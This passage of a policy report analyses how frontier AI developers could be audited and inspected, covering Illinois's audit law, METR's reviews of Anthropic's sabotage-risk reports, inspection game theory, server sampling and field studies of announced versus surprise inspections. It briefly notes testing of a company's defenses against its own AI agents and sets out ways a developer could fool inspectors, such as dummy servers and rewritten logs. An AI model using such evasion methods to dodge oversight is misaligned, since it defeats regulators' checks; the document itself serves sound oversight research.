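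The Act also has a gap at its compute threshold. A company that secretly used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model could declare 9 × 10^25 and, if it had no other model above the threshold, fall outside the law. It would then have no duty to hire an auditor, who might have discovered the false declaration.

For security reasons, a developer may require the auditor to read everything on its premises and may forbid taking notes, copying files or removing material. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor who leaves without a copy of a log can't tell a year later whether the developer has altered it. A cryptographic commitment to the log would solve this if the developer let the auditor take the commitment away.

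Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The lead auditor must sign the report, describe the method and list any material departures from the rules. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, so embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

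Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. Two law firm articles, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), single out Illinois's audit requirement as something the other two laws lack. California does require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it sets no minimum for that use. In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

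### What outside reviewers have seen

Much of the public record on outside reviews comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and other material from the company. METR agreed with the conclusion. It could also judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which readers of the public version alone cannot do. However, METR's job was to critique the evidence Anthropic had selected and the argument it had built.

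The two organizations repeated the exercise in 2026. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted text and other materials. A few weeks later, it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but noted that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it, which could add to the danger. Although METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, it publicly criticized the company's methods and suggested, among other things, that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use the models.

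The broadest exercise so far led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The companies could not veto the final report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

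METR's summary of what the four companies provided includes no compute records or raw training logs. Other outside reviews seem to have lacked them too. Brundage and colleagues found that by January 2026 evaluators had rarely, if ever, received even basic documentation of how a model was trained. The deepest access they knew of was tests through an API (a software connection to the model), a few internal documents, some of the models' reasoning, model versions without the usual safeguards, a single staff interview and private assurances from the companies. No public account appears to describe an outside reviewer checking a frontier developer's compute figure against its logs or chips.

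Ansari reviewed the rules on compute in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found no independent technical means of verifying what developers report. Outside review of training compute therefore remained roughly at AAL-1, where the auditor relies on the company's own statements.

METR acknowledges that any of the four companies could have dropped out before approving its material, without any public announcement. It also says that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It made these choices partly because its work depends on good relations with developers. According to METR, the companies have given it access to models and the tokens to run them. A reviewer can therefore depend on a company even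 if it doesn't charge the company for its work.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and they hired the auditors themselves. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors could lose their license for filing inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, a factory reported paying about $480 for an audit that could cost around $800 to do properly, and some auditors were evidently inventing their readings.

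Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system and kept the other 240 on the old one as a control group. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a flat $900 from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings.

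Auditors in the control group, which kept the old system, reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the control group falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining.

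The researchers introduced the changes together, so the separate effects of random assignment, the central pool and the repeat visits are unknown. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in the first year.

Illinois has adopted only a small part of this package. Its law bars financial interests between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else the next year, and nobody repeats the auditor's work. An auditor who wants the next contract therefore has much the same reason to be lenient as auditors in Gujarat had under the old system.

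The comparison with textile mills is less discouraging because a frontier developer's audit will get far more public attention, and an AI auditor caught inventing results would probably lose its other clients too. Random assignment might be hard to copy, though, when only a handful of organizations have the expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy could pay auditors instead, but say there is too little evidence to choose among them. A central fund would be easy to combine with assigned auditors.

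Measurements are harder to repeat for a training run than for a chimney. The engineers in Gujarat could take a fresh sample of the smoke ten days later, but once a training run is over, a second team can only go back to the records. It could draw a different sample of logs or ask the cloud company for its own figures. But if the developer had falsified all its records before the first audit so that they agreed with each other, repeating the audit from the same files would give the same wrong answer.

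### Whether a pre-arranged audit can catch deception

Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, and those with better incentives still reported many violations that the others hid. Critics of audits sometimes claim that an auditor who comes by appointment and takes the company's money cannot find deliberate deception, but these results contradict the part about appointments.

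The results also give a rough estimate of how much the factories gained from knowing the date. Under the new system, scheduled audits still showed compliance about 5 percentage points more often than the unannounced repeat visits. The gap was about 11 points for water pollution. For air pollution, the audits found slightly less compliance than the surprise visits, even though a factory can easily run its filters or turn down its boilers for a day. Dishonest auditors may account for some of the remaining gap, and the researchers did not set out to measure the effect of notice. Still, most of the false reporting under the old system came from the auditors' incentives.

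The Gujarat trial is less informative about honest auditors whom a company fools, because the problem there was auditors who knew, or didn't care, that their numbers were wrong. Paying an AI auditor from a central pool would give it a reason to look hard, but would not help it recognize a carefully forged training log. To detect the forgery, the auditor needs evidence the developer cannot secretly change, such as a utility's meter readings or a commitment lodged before the audit. With that evidence, the auditor could expose a false chip count even if the audit were arranged months ahead.

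The claim is therefore too strong for all audits, but it fairly describes the reviews that AI developers have undergone so far. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect intentional concealment and that an AAL-2 audit would miss sophisticated fraud. Both are also likely to focus on the models the company has put forward, so they would probably miss a secret training run.

Defenders of cooperative audits reply that a surprise visit often produces files nobody can interpret. If estimates of training compute from the chips and from the model differ by a factor of two, the quickest way to find out whether the reason is innocent is to ask an engineer who worked on the run. An engineer questioned during a raid, with a lawyer in the room, may say as little as possible. METR's reviewers got to work with unreleased models, and company staff spent considerable time helping them.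 METR also drew on a separate project, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which an embedded tester probed the company's defenses against its own AI agents. Officials probably wouldn't get this kind of cooperation at the start of an unannounced inspection.

This is a good argument for cooperative audits, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A company with an undeclared cluster can share everything else freely, then withdraw if the auditor's questions might expose the cluster. Any participant in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. That would work only if the contract let the auditor say publicly that the company had refused or withdrawn.

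They also suggest placing auditors permanently inside the company, with at least as much access as an ordinary employee. American regulators already do this at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. An embedded auditor can ask for explanations every day, and the company has no single date to prepare for. But over the years the auditor may grow too friendly with the staff, and a company could still run a secret project in a building the auditor never visits.

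## The theory of inspections with and without notice

A developer that knows when inspectors are coming can decide whether hiding a violation is worthwhile. Economists and mathematicians study such decisions with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the subject to Cold War arms control and a 1962 paper by Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In theory, surprise inspections work better when a warning would let the developer destroy evidence. When the evidence lasts, notice may make no difference, and when inspectors are very scarce, announcing inspections can deter more violations than surprise.

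### A simple inspection game

Suppose a developer would gain 100 (in millions of euros, say) from a forbidden training run, and the fine is 1,000. The chance of a visit in a given year is 0.2, and an unannounced visit finds the violation with probability 0.6. The developer keeps its gain even if the inspector catches it, and it cares only about money. Its expected fine is:

0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 120

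This is more than the gain, so the developer complies. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) defines deterrence as the inspectee expecting to do worse by breaking the rule than by keeping it.

Now suppose the inspector announces each visit, and the developer uses the time to delete logs and coach its staff. The preparation costs 10 and cuts the detection probability to 0.1. The developer pays for it only when a visit is coming, so the expected cost of cheating is:

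0.2 × (10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 22

Cheating is now worthwhile, and to deter it again by visiting more often, the inspector would have to raise the chance of a visit to 100/110, or about 0.91.

| | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability per visit | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of cheating, with a 0.2 chance of a visit | 120 | 22 |
| Chance of a visit needed to deter | 0.17 | 0.91 |
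| Fine needed to deter, with a 0.2 chance of a visit | 833 | 4,900 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured detection probabilities for inspections of AI developers. The result depends mostly on how far preparation lowers the probability of detection. If it fell only to 0.5, the expected cost of cheating would be 102 and the developer would still comply, but only just.

The assumed fine, ten times the gain, is also high. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. With a fine of 300, unannounced visits would deter cheating if the yearly probability of a visit were at least 0.56. Announced visits wouldn't deter it even if they happened every year, because a prepared cheater would expect to lose only 40.

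### What a clean report shows

An inspection should also help the inspector judge whether a developer is cheating, and a visit can be poor evidence of this even when the threat of it deters cheating. If 200 of 1,000 developers are cheating, the inspector starts with a 20% suspicion of each. If unannounced visits catch 120 of the cheats and honest developers never set off a false alarm, 880 developers get a clean report, including 80 cheats. The chance that a developer with a clean report is cheating is then 80/880, or about 9%.

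Announced visits miss 180 of the 200 cheats. The chance is then 180/980, or about 18%, so a clean announced report has barely changed the inspector's mind. In general, if p is the suspicion beforehand and d the detection probability, the suspicion after a clean report is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

It would take nine clean announced visits to reassure the inspector as much as one clean unannounced visit. This assumes that each visit is an independent test. A developer that has fooled the inspector once can probably do it again in the same way, so later visits would add less than this calculation suggests.

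False alarms make an alarm weaker evidence of cheating. If innocent discrepancies in the records raise an alarm at 5% of honest developers, the chance that a developer is cheating is 75% when an unannounced visit raises an alarm. The chance is only 33% when the visit was announced, because the inspector catches so few cheats. Notice might reduce false alarms, though, since an honest company would have time to put its records in order.

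The number of violations found is a poor guide to which kind of visit works better. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, separates a *detection effect*, the change in the share of violations that inspectors find, from a *deterrence effect*, the change in how many violations firms commit. The two push the count in opposite directions. Announced visits to 100 sites with 20 cheats would find two of them. If a switch to surprise visits deterred all but three of the cheats, the inspectors would again find about two. (Makofske could separate the effects in data on food inspections, where scheduled visits found 53% fewer of the violations that inspectors test for.)

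### Random samples

An inspector at a large data center can't examine everything. If a share q of the items is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose 200 of a site's 10,000 servers are fakes (q = 2%), perhaps empty cases standing in for machines that the developer has moved elsewhere. Checking 150 servers finds at least one fake about 95% of the time. The size of the site hardly matters, so 150 checks would work about as well at a site with 100,000 servers if 2% were fake. The inspector needs a bigger sample when fakes are rarer, about 600 checks if only 0.5% of the servers are fake.

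If checking a fake exposes it only half the time, the chance of finding one with 150 checks falls to about 78%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to yearly audits of companies that handle personal data. An auditor who examines 8 of 20 controls, and recognizes a faulty one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one year and about a 69% chance over three years. The analysis favors better checks and better-targeted samples over more auditors.

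All of this assumes that the developer can neither predict nor influence the sample. If it learns which 150 servers the inspector will open, it can put real machines in those places, and the chance of finding a fake drops to zero. If it learns only that the inspector will stay in one hall, it can move the fakes to another. It might also say that certain racks are under maintenance, or hand over a list of 9,800 servers that leaves out the 200 fakes, in which case even a random sample from the list would miss them.

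A developer can therefore know the date of a visit without knowing which servers will be checked. An inspector who announces the visit a week ahead, obtains a full inventory, and draws the server numbers at random on arrival keeps much of the benefit of surprise. To be safe, the developer would have to replace all 200 fakes, and finding 200 servers with working AI chips in a week is difficult. This protection is weaker for logs unless an earlier commitment has fixed their contents, because a program can rewrite every file before the inspector picks one.

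### Announcing the odds but not the date

So far the inspector has visited with a fixed probability of 0.2. A real regulator may find that rate hard to maintain. If all developers comply, visits find no violations, so the regulator is tempted to save money by visiting less often, and developers that notice may start to cheat.

Suppose a visit costs the inspector 3 and catching a violation is worth 50. If a surprise visit catches a violation with probability 0.6, it is worth making when the chance of cheating is above 10%, because 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3. Cheating is worthwhile when the chance of a visit is below one sixth. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the game settles at these thresholds, so the developer cheats 10% of the time and the inspector visits one sixth of the time. With notice and the same preparation as before, the developer cheats 60% of the time, even though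 the inspector visits 91% of the time.

In the game with surprise visits, doubling the fine leads the inspector to halve the visits, while the developer cheats as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and finds the same pattern in a model where one AI system solves problems and another audits it.

The inspector can escape the paradox by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and sticking to them. The mathematician Michael Maschler analyzed this approach in 1966. Game theorists now call it *inspector leadership*, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes as announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the announced odds are even slightly above one sixth, the developer complies all the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the inspector as spinning a roulette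 wheel whose odds the inspectee can verify, though nobody knows the result before the spin. This is a good argument for publishing an inspection policy, but not for publishing the dates.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, and found that telling the inspectee the procedures beforehand still leads to legal behavior under reasonable assumptions. *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* is a proposal for plants that handle low-enriched uranium. It uses the leadership game to examine whether the extra deterrence from unpredictable visits could change how many visits inspectors need.

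Keeping the odds of an inspection secret can weaken deterrence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that people facing a hidden audit policy respond to their own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. A developer that puts the chance of a visit at 0.1, when it is really 0.2, expects a fine of only 60 and cheats, though the inspector may still catch it.

An announcement also has to remain believable. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits, and learns from whether audits happen. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the inspector can make the promised visits, and expects no visits if it can't. The developer's expected fine starts at 108, which is enough to deter it. After three years without a visit, the developer is less sure, and its expected fine has fallen to about 99. A new regulator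 with few staff, such as the AI Office, might therefore want to make some visits early.

With only a handful of large AI developers, it would also take many years of visits to tell whether the true probability of an inspection was 0.2 or 0.1. It would help if the regulator held a public draw, or if it deposited a cryptographic commitment to each year's inspection dates and the method for drawing them, and opened it at the end of the year.

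### Visits that the developer can count

Dresher's game models an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the inspectee can count. The inspectee breaks the rule at most once, and the inspector catches it only by visiting in the same period. Suppose the inspector has one visit in four quarters, and the inspectee would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from being caught. The inspector's best plan gives the visit a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance of falling in the last. A violator still escapes detection 80% of the time. It can break the rule immediately, or wait until the visit has passed and then break it without risk.

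Announcing the odds only partly solves this. In Maschler's version, the inspectee obeys until the inspector has no visits left, then breaks the rule. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare a fixed number of visits with a plan that fixes only the average number. If the inspector makes a separate draw each quarter, a visit in March doesn't make one in June any less likely. The drawback is that some years will bring more visits than the average and so cost more.

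Dresher assumed that a violation leaves no trace after its period ends. This fits a secret job on declared chips reasonably well if the developer erases the logs, but it fits an undeclared cluster poorly, because the cluster is still there next quarter. He also assumed that the inspectee sees every visit, which fits on-site inspections well. Finally, he assumed that a visit at the right time always detects the violation. That is too optimistic for a data center, where a chip's activity doesn't reveal what it is computing.

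The leadership result also requires that the inspector know roughly what the developer stands to gain. A regulator that thinks the gain is 100 when it is 500 will announce odds that are far too low. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because even the developer may not know what a model will be worth.

### Announcing where inspectors will go

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) makes the best-known economic argument for announcing enforcement. Lazear asked whether police with too few cars to patrol every road should reveal where they are, and whether teachers should reveal what is on the test. The answer depends on how burdensome monitoring and good behavior are. When good behavior is very burdensome, an incentive spread over every road or topic may be too weak to change behavior, so it is better to concentrate it on the announced ones.

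The same reasoning works with the numbers from the simple game. Suppose ten developers have one data center each, and an inspector can make one visit a year. If the inspector keeps the choice secret, each developer faces a 10% chance of a visit and an expected fine of 60 for cheating, so all ten cheat. If the inspector names one site in advance and the developer there can't hide anything, that developer expects a fine of 600 for cheating, so one developer complies instead of none.

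If the regulator makes two visits a year and keeps the sites secret, each developer faces an expected fine of 120 and all ten comply, whereas naming the two sites would deter only the two developers there. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a small inspectorate might manage two visits a year. Lazear's case for announcing the sites would then apply mainly if each visit took so much expert time that the regulator could make hardly any.

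A week's notice also lets a developer hide a good deal, whereas a driver can't hide speeding from a patrol car that is watching. In the example, preparation would reduce the named developer's expected loss from 600 to 110, which is only just enough to deter it. Lazear's argument therefore suits continuous monitoring of a named site better than a single visit to inspect past records. Even then, a developer with several sites could move the run to an unwatched one, much as a driver can speed up after passing the patrol.

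### Competition, fines and tip-offs

In the simple game the gain from cheating is always 100, but among competing firms it depends on what the others do. *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019) models a few competing firms that choose how much to produce, whether to comply and how much to spend on avoiding detection. Surprise inspections can lead to more or less compliance than announced ones, depending on the number of firms, demand and the cost of complying. Raising the fine or the probability of inspection can also either raise or lower compliance.

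Part of this theoretical model fits AI well, because there are few large developers and they can spend heavily on avoidance. Its form of competition fits less well, because AI developers compete largely on what their models can do and how soon they release them. The theoretical model is a reason to doubt that surprise inspections always bring more compliance, but it doesn't show that announced inspections would work better for AI.

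An earlier paper, *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2014), adds a supervisor whose effort is burdensome and hard to observe. If an inspector doesn't look very hard, a surprise visit may have a detection probability much lower than 0.6, and the regulator may not know it.

Notice also affects how large a fine should be. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* concludes that a regulator maximizing welfare should set the highest possible fine if inspections are unannounced, but perhaps a lower one if they are announced. The likely reason is that a larger fine gives developers who have notice more reason to conceal violations. With a fine of 1,000, cutting the probability of detection from 0.6 to 0.1 saves a cheating developer an expected 500 per inspection. With a fine of 100, it saves only 50, so the developer would spend much less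 on concealment.

A surprise inspection gives anyone who knows about it in advance a secret to sell. *Anti‐Corruption Policies for Surprise Inspections* examines firms that pay an informant to warn them of a visit. In the simple game, a warning would reduce a cheating developer's expected loss from 600 to 110, so it would be worth up to 490. If the developer got free warnings before more than about a fifth of the visits, it would no longer expect to lose by cheating. A leak is a real possibility because the AI Office must tell a national authority, and sometimes a judge, about an inspection in advance. An inspector who relies on surprise should tell as few people as possible, as late as possible.

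### Evidence that lasts until the next visit

An argument for announcing inspections comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers visits between inspectors' full annual inventories. It assumes that the operator wants to hide a violation for as long as possible, and that the next inventory is certain to find it.

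Suppose there is one visit between inventories, it never misses a violation, and everyone knows it will take place at the end of June. An operator that starts cheating in January has six months until the visit, and one that starts in July has six months until the inventory. The operator gains nothing from knowing the date, so the inspector may as well announce it. Avenhaus and Krieger conceded that this was an odd recommendation for a study of unannounced inspections. Their result matches that of Avenhaus and Morton Canty's earlier model from 2005, in which the inspector also plans each visit as the year goes on.

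Secrecy does help if the operator has to choose at the beginning of the year when it will start cheating, before it can see when the inspector comes. A well-chosen random inspection date then cuts the expected time to detection from six months to about 4.4. It also lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. If a year of undetected cheating is worth 100, the penalty has to exceed 50 with an announced visit in June, but only about 37 with the random date. An AI developer is probably somewhere between an operator that must commit to a date and one that can wait for the inspection, since it must book chips and prepare data well ahead but can usually delay the start of a run.

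The model also requires that notice doesn't make the visit less effective. That is reasonable for seals on nuclear fuel casks, because a broken seal is hard to repair convincingly. If a visit instead detects a violation with probability 0.6, the best date is in mid-May and the expected time to detection is 7.5 months. If notice cuts that probability to 0.1, the best date moves to early February and the expected time rises to almost 11 months.

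Chips resemble the casks in this respect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million, and argues that financial and procurement records are well suited to uncovering such spending. It adds that physically inspecting even one site in a distributed network could expose the rest. An announced count of chips could therefore still be informative, but an inventory in December would not find logs deleted in March.

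Even when a violation leaves lasting evidence, inspectors may find it too late. A developer could start a training run the day after the June visit and finish before the inventory. Avenhaus and Krieger's later book treats this as a *critical time* problem, in which inspectors succeed only if they detect the violation before a deadline. For nuclear material, the deadline is based on how long it takes to turn it into weapon components, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

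In the simplest critical time game from the 2010 study, the inspector can visit once, on one of three dates, and does best by choosing each date with a one-third chance. If the inspector announced the date, the operator could safely cheat on one of the others. A regulator that only wants an accurate compute figure may be content to discover a training run after it has finished. To stop a developer from completing a forbidden model, however, the inspector has to arrive during the run, and the developer must not know when the visit will be.

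## Studies comparing announced and unannounced inspections

Researchers have compared announced and unannounced inspections in other industries, at restaurants, hospitals and truck stops, to see how much a warning changes the results. Inspectors usually found fewer violations when the firm knew they were coming. Some researchers count this as a benefit of notice, and others as evidence of cheating.

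Both can be right, because a firm warned of a visit may fix its problems for good, clean up for the visit and then relapse, or hide the problems without fixing them. Inspectors on the announced visit see the same thing in each case. To tell the cases apart, researchers need a later surprise visit or a separate measure of the harm.

| What the firm did with the warning | Violations at the announced visit | Violations at a later surprise visit | Harm to the public |
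|---|---|---|---|
| Improved for good | Fewer | Fewer | Falls and stays lower |
| Cleaned up temporarily | Fewer | As many as before | Falls only around the visit |
| Concealed the problem | Fewer | As many as before, unless still hidden | Does not fall |

### Randomized trials

In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and kept a control group on the usual unannounced ones. After adjustment for food type, season, inspector and a few other factors, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89% in the restaurants that got notice, and the odds of a dirty equipment violation fell by 81%. A restaurant that had a 50% chance of a hygiene violation before would have about a 10% chance with notice. The control group showed no change.

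The trial measured only what inspectors found, so all three explanations remain possible. Hands and equipment are among the easiest things in a kitchen to clean before an inspection. If the inspectors recorded these results at the announced visits, cleaning that morning would produce the same numbers as a lasting change of habits.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that found almost no effect from prior notice. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark, and 23 took part between August 2014 and March 2015. The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the surveyors and let it assume that the survey would take up the two days before. The surveyors came on those two days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated departments on 113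 indicators, covering matters such as identifying patients correctly and giving them the right medicine.

The surveyors made 16,202 usable ratings. They found full compliance in 96.0% of ratings at hospitals inspected without notice and 96.5% at those given notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected surprise visits to double the share of faults, from 5% to 10%.

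This trial also measured what inspectors found, but the warned hospitals had little reason to prepare. The participants had agreed that the results would stay private and not affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining that preparing for surveys took time away from patients, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have chosen to do nothing. The other 12 hospitals were only partly surprised, since they also knew a survey was coming.

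The trial also does not rule out a moderate effect. Ratings from the same hospital resembled one another much more than the researchers had planned for, so the 16,202 ratings contain less information than that many independent ratings would. The confidence interval extends to a fault rate 2.5 percentage points higher at the hospitals given no warning. Only 3.5% of ratings at the warned hospitals showed a fault, so surprise visits might still have found about 70% more faults.

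Ehlers and colleagues describe an earlier Australian pilot, which indicated that more organizations would miss the accreditation threshold if surveyors came at short notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals after another trial in 2017, and gives 48 hours as an example of such notice. One aim of the change is to keep hospitals ready all year, which the Danish trial couldn't test because it looked at each hospital only once.

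Two other randomized trials varied how predictable enforcement was and then measured what people did when no inspector was watching. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with Chilean officials who audited fish vendors to enforce a ban on selling hake each September, when the fish reproduces. The researchers randomly varied the predictability and frequency of the audits and sent mystery shoppers to ask for illegal hake, according to the *Slippery Fish* brief.

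Audits on an unpredictable schedule cut illegal sales more than audits on a predictable one. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reported in an earlier version of the paper that very frequent audits backfired, because vendors learned faster how to avoid the fines. The shoppers could still buy fish that the officials had missed, which is good evidence of concealment. A campaign aimed at consumers achieved about two-thirds of the gains of the best audit schedule, and the government chose to expand the campaign.

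In the other trial, reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) varied the location of checkpoints for drunk drivers, rather than the timing, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, while others rotated it among three. The researchers measured the harm itself and found that rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. They also found clear evidence that drivers learned from experience and adapted, so enforcement can become predictable even if nobody announces it.

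### Restaurants that saw the inspector coming

Health inspectors in Las Vegas don't announce their visits, but when a casino, hotel or mall houses several restaurants, they often check more than one in a single trip. The restaurants inspected after the first have some time to prepare. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first and when it was inspected later. Inspectors gave restaurants 21% more demerits and cited them for 31% more critical violations when they inspected them first.

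The difference came mostly from faults that staff could fix quickly. Makofske found no significant difference for the most serious hazards, which are rare and often take longer to fix than the warning allowed. Makofske's tests largely ruled out other explanations, such as inspectors getting tired or starting with the restaurants they expected to be worst.

Los Angeles has similar buildings, but its records give only the date of each inspection. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used 9,545 inspections to compare days when inspectors visited one establishment in a building with days when they visited several. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.27% more major critical violations on days with a single inspection. These figures probably understate the effect of a warning, because the group for days with several inspections includes the first establishment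 visited each day, which had no warning.

In both cities, Makofske measured what inspectors found. Kitchens looked better with a warning of perhaps an hour or two, but the results don't show how the kitchens were run in the following weeks. Data from Maricopa County, Arizona, help answer that question.

In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County switched from surprise visits to scheduled video calls for inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes. Staff had to show the inspector thermometer readings and test strips for cleaning solutions. Makofske found a 53% drop in violations across five faults that inspectors check with such tests, whether in person or by video, so the camera's limited view is unlikely to explain the drop. When the county later resumed surprise visits to the same kitchens, the drop disappeared entirely.

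According to Makofske's 2025 revision, inspectors found 41% fewer violations overall on the video calls. At the first surprise visit afterwards, they found 28% more than before the switch. The kitchens seem to have relaxed their everyday standards once they knew that no inspector would arrive unannounced. By the second surprise visit, violations were roughly back to their old level.

Almost all of the drop in the five tested faults appeared on a kitchen's first call, before staff could have learned the better hygiene that county officials hoped the calls would teach. The remaining explanations are temporary clean-ups and concealment. At least some of the compliance was real but temporary, since a refrigerator at the right temperature during a call was in fact cold enough, if only for that hour.

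In Minneapolis, part of the improvement seen at announced restaurant inspections seems to have lasted. From June 2002, the city planned one announced and one surprise inspection a year for restaurants with high-risk food operations. The announced inspection started with a long interview about the hazards in that kitchen. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues) examined 1,314 inspections from 2001 to 2003. The median number of critical violations was four at surprise inspections before the announced one, two at the announced inspection, and three at surprise inspections afterwards, so on these rough figures half the improvement was temporary.

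After a restaurant had an announced inspection, inspectors on later surprise visits were 60% less likely to cite it for failing to prevent cross-contamination, and 30% less likely to cite its manager for poor knowledge of food safety. Restaurants that received only surprise visits didn't improve on either point. However, the city hadn't chosen the restaurants at random. Those selected for announced inspections had started out worse in several respects, so some of them might have improved anyway.

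Restaurants that had received an announced inspection, however, drew more customer complaints of foodborne illness, with 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months against 6.7 for restaurants that never had one. This is partly because the restaurants in the first group were larger, and larger restaurants drew more of these complaints. But complaints about the first group had also risen since before the announced inspection. Complaints are a crude measure of harm, and there were too few confirmed outbreaks to compare, so the figures do not establish that notice made people ill. They are still a reason to doubt that a better inspection record meant safer food.

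### Announced campaigns on the highways

The best evidence in favor of notice comes from trucking. Several times a year, inspectors in North America hold short blitzes in which they stop far more trucks than usual, and they announce most of these months ahead. Balthrop (2023), in *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?*, analyzed nearly 10 million American inspections from 2012 to 2016. Firms that could comply cheaply and would find it costly to avoid inspection improved their compliance before and during announced blitzes. Unannounced blitzes changed neither compliance nor avoidance.

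Gordon (2022) reports in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* that announcing a blitz on equipment cut maintenance violations by 1.8% over about two months, while announcing one on drivers' conduct cut driver violations by 1.2% for two weeks. Because large fleets account for most of the miles driven, even a small improvement affects a lot of traffic.

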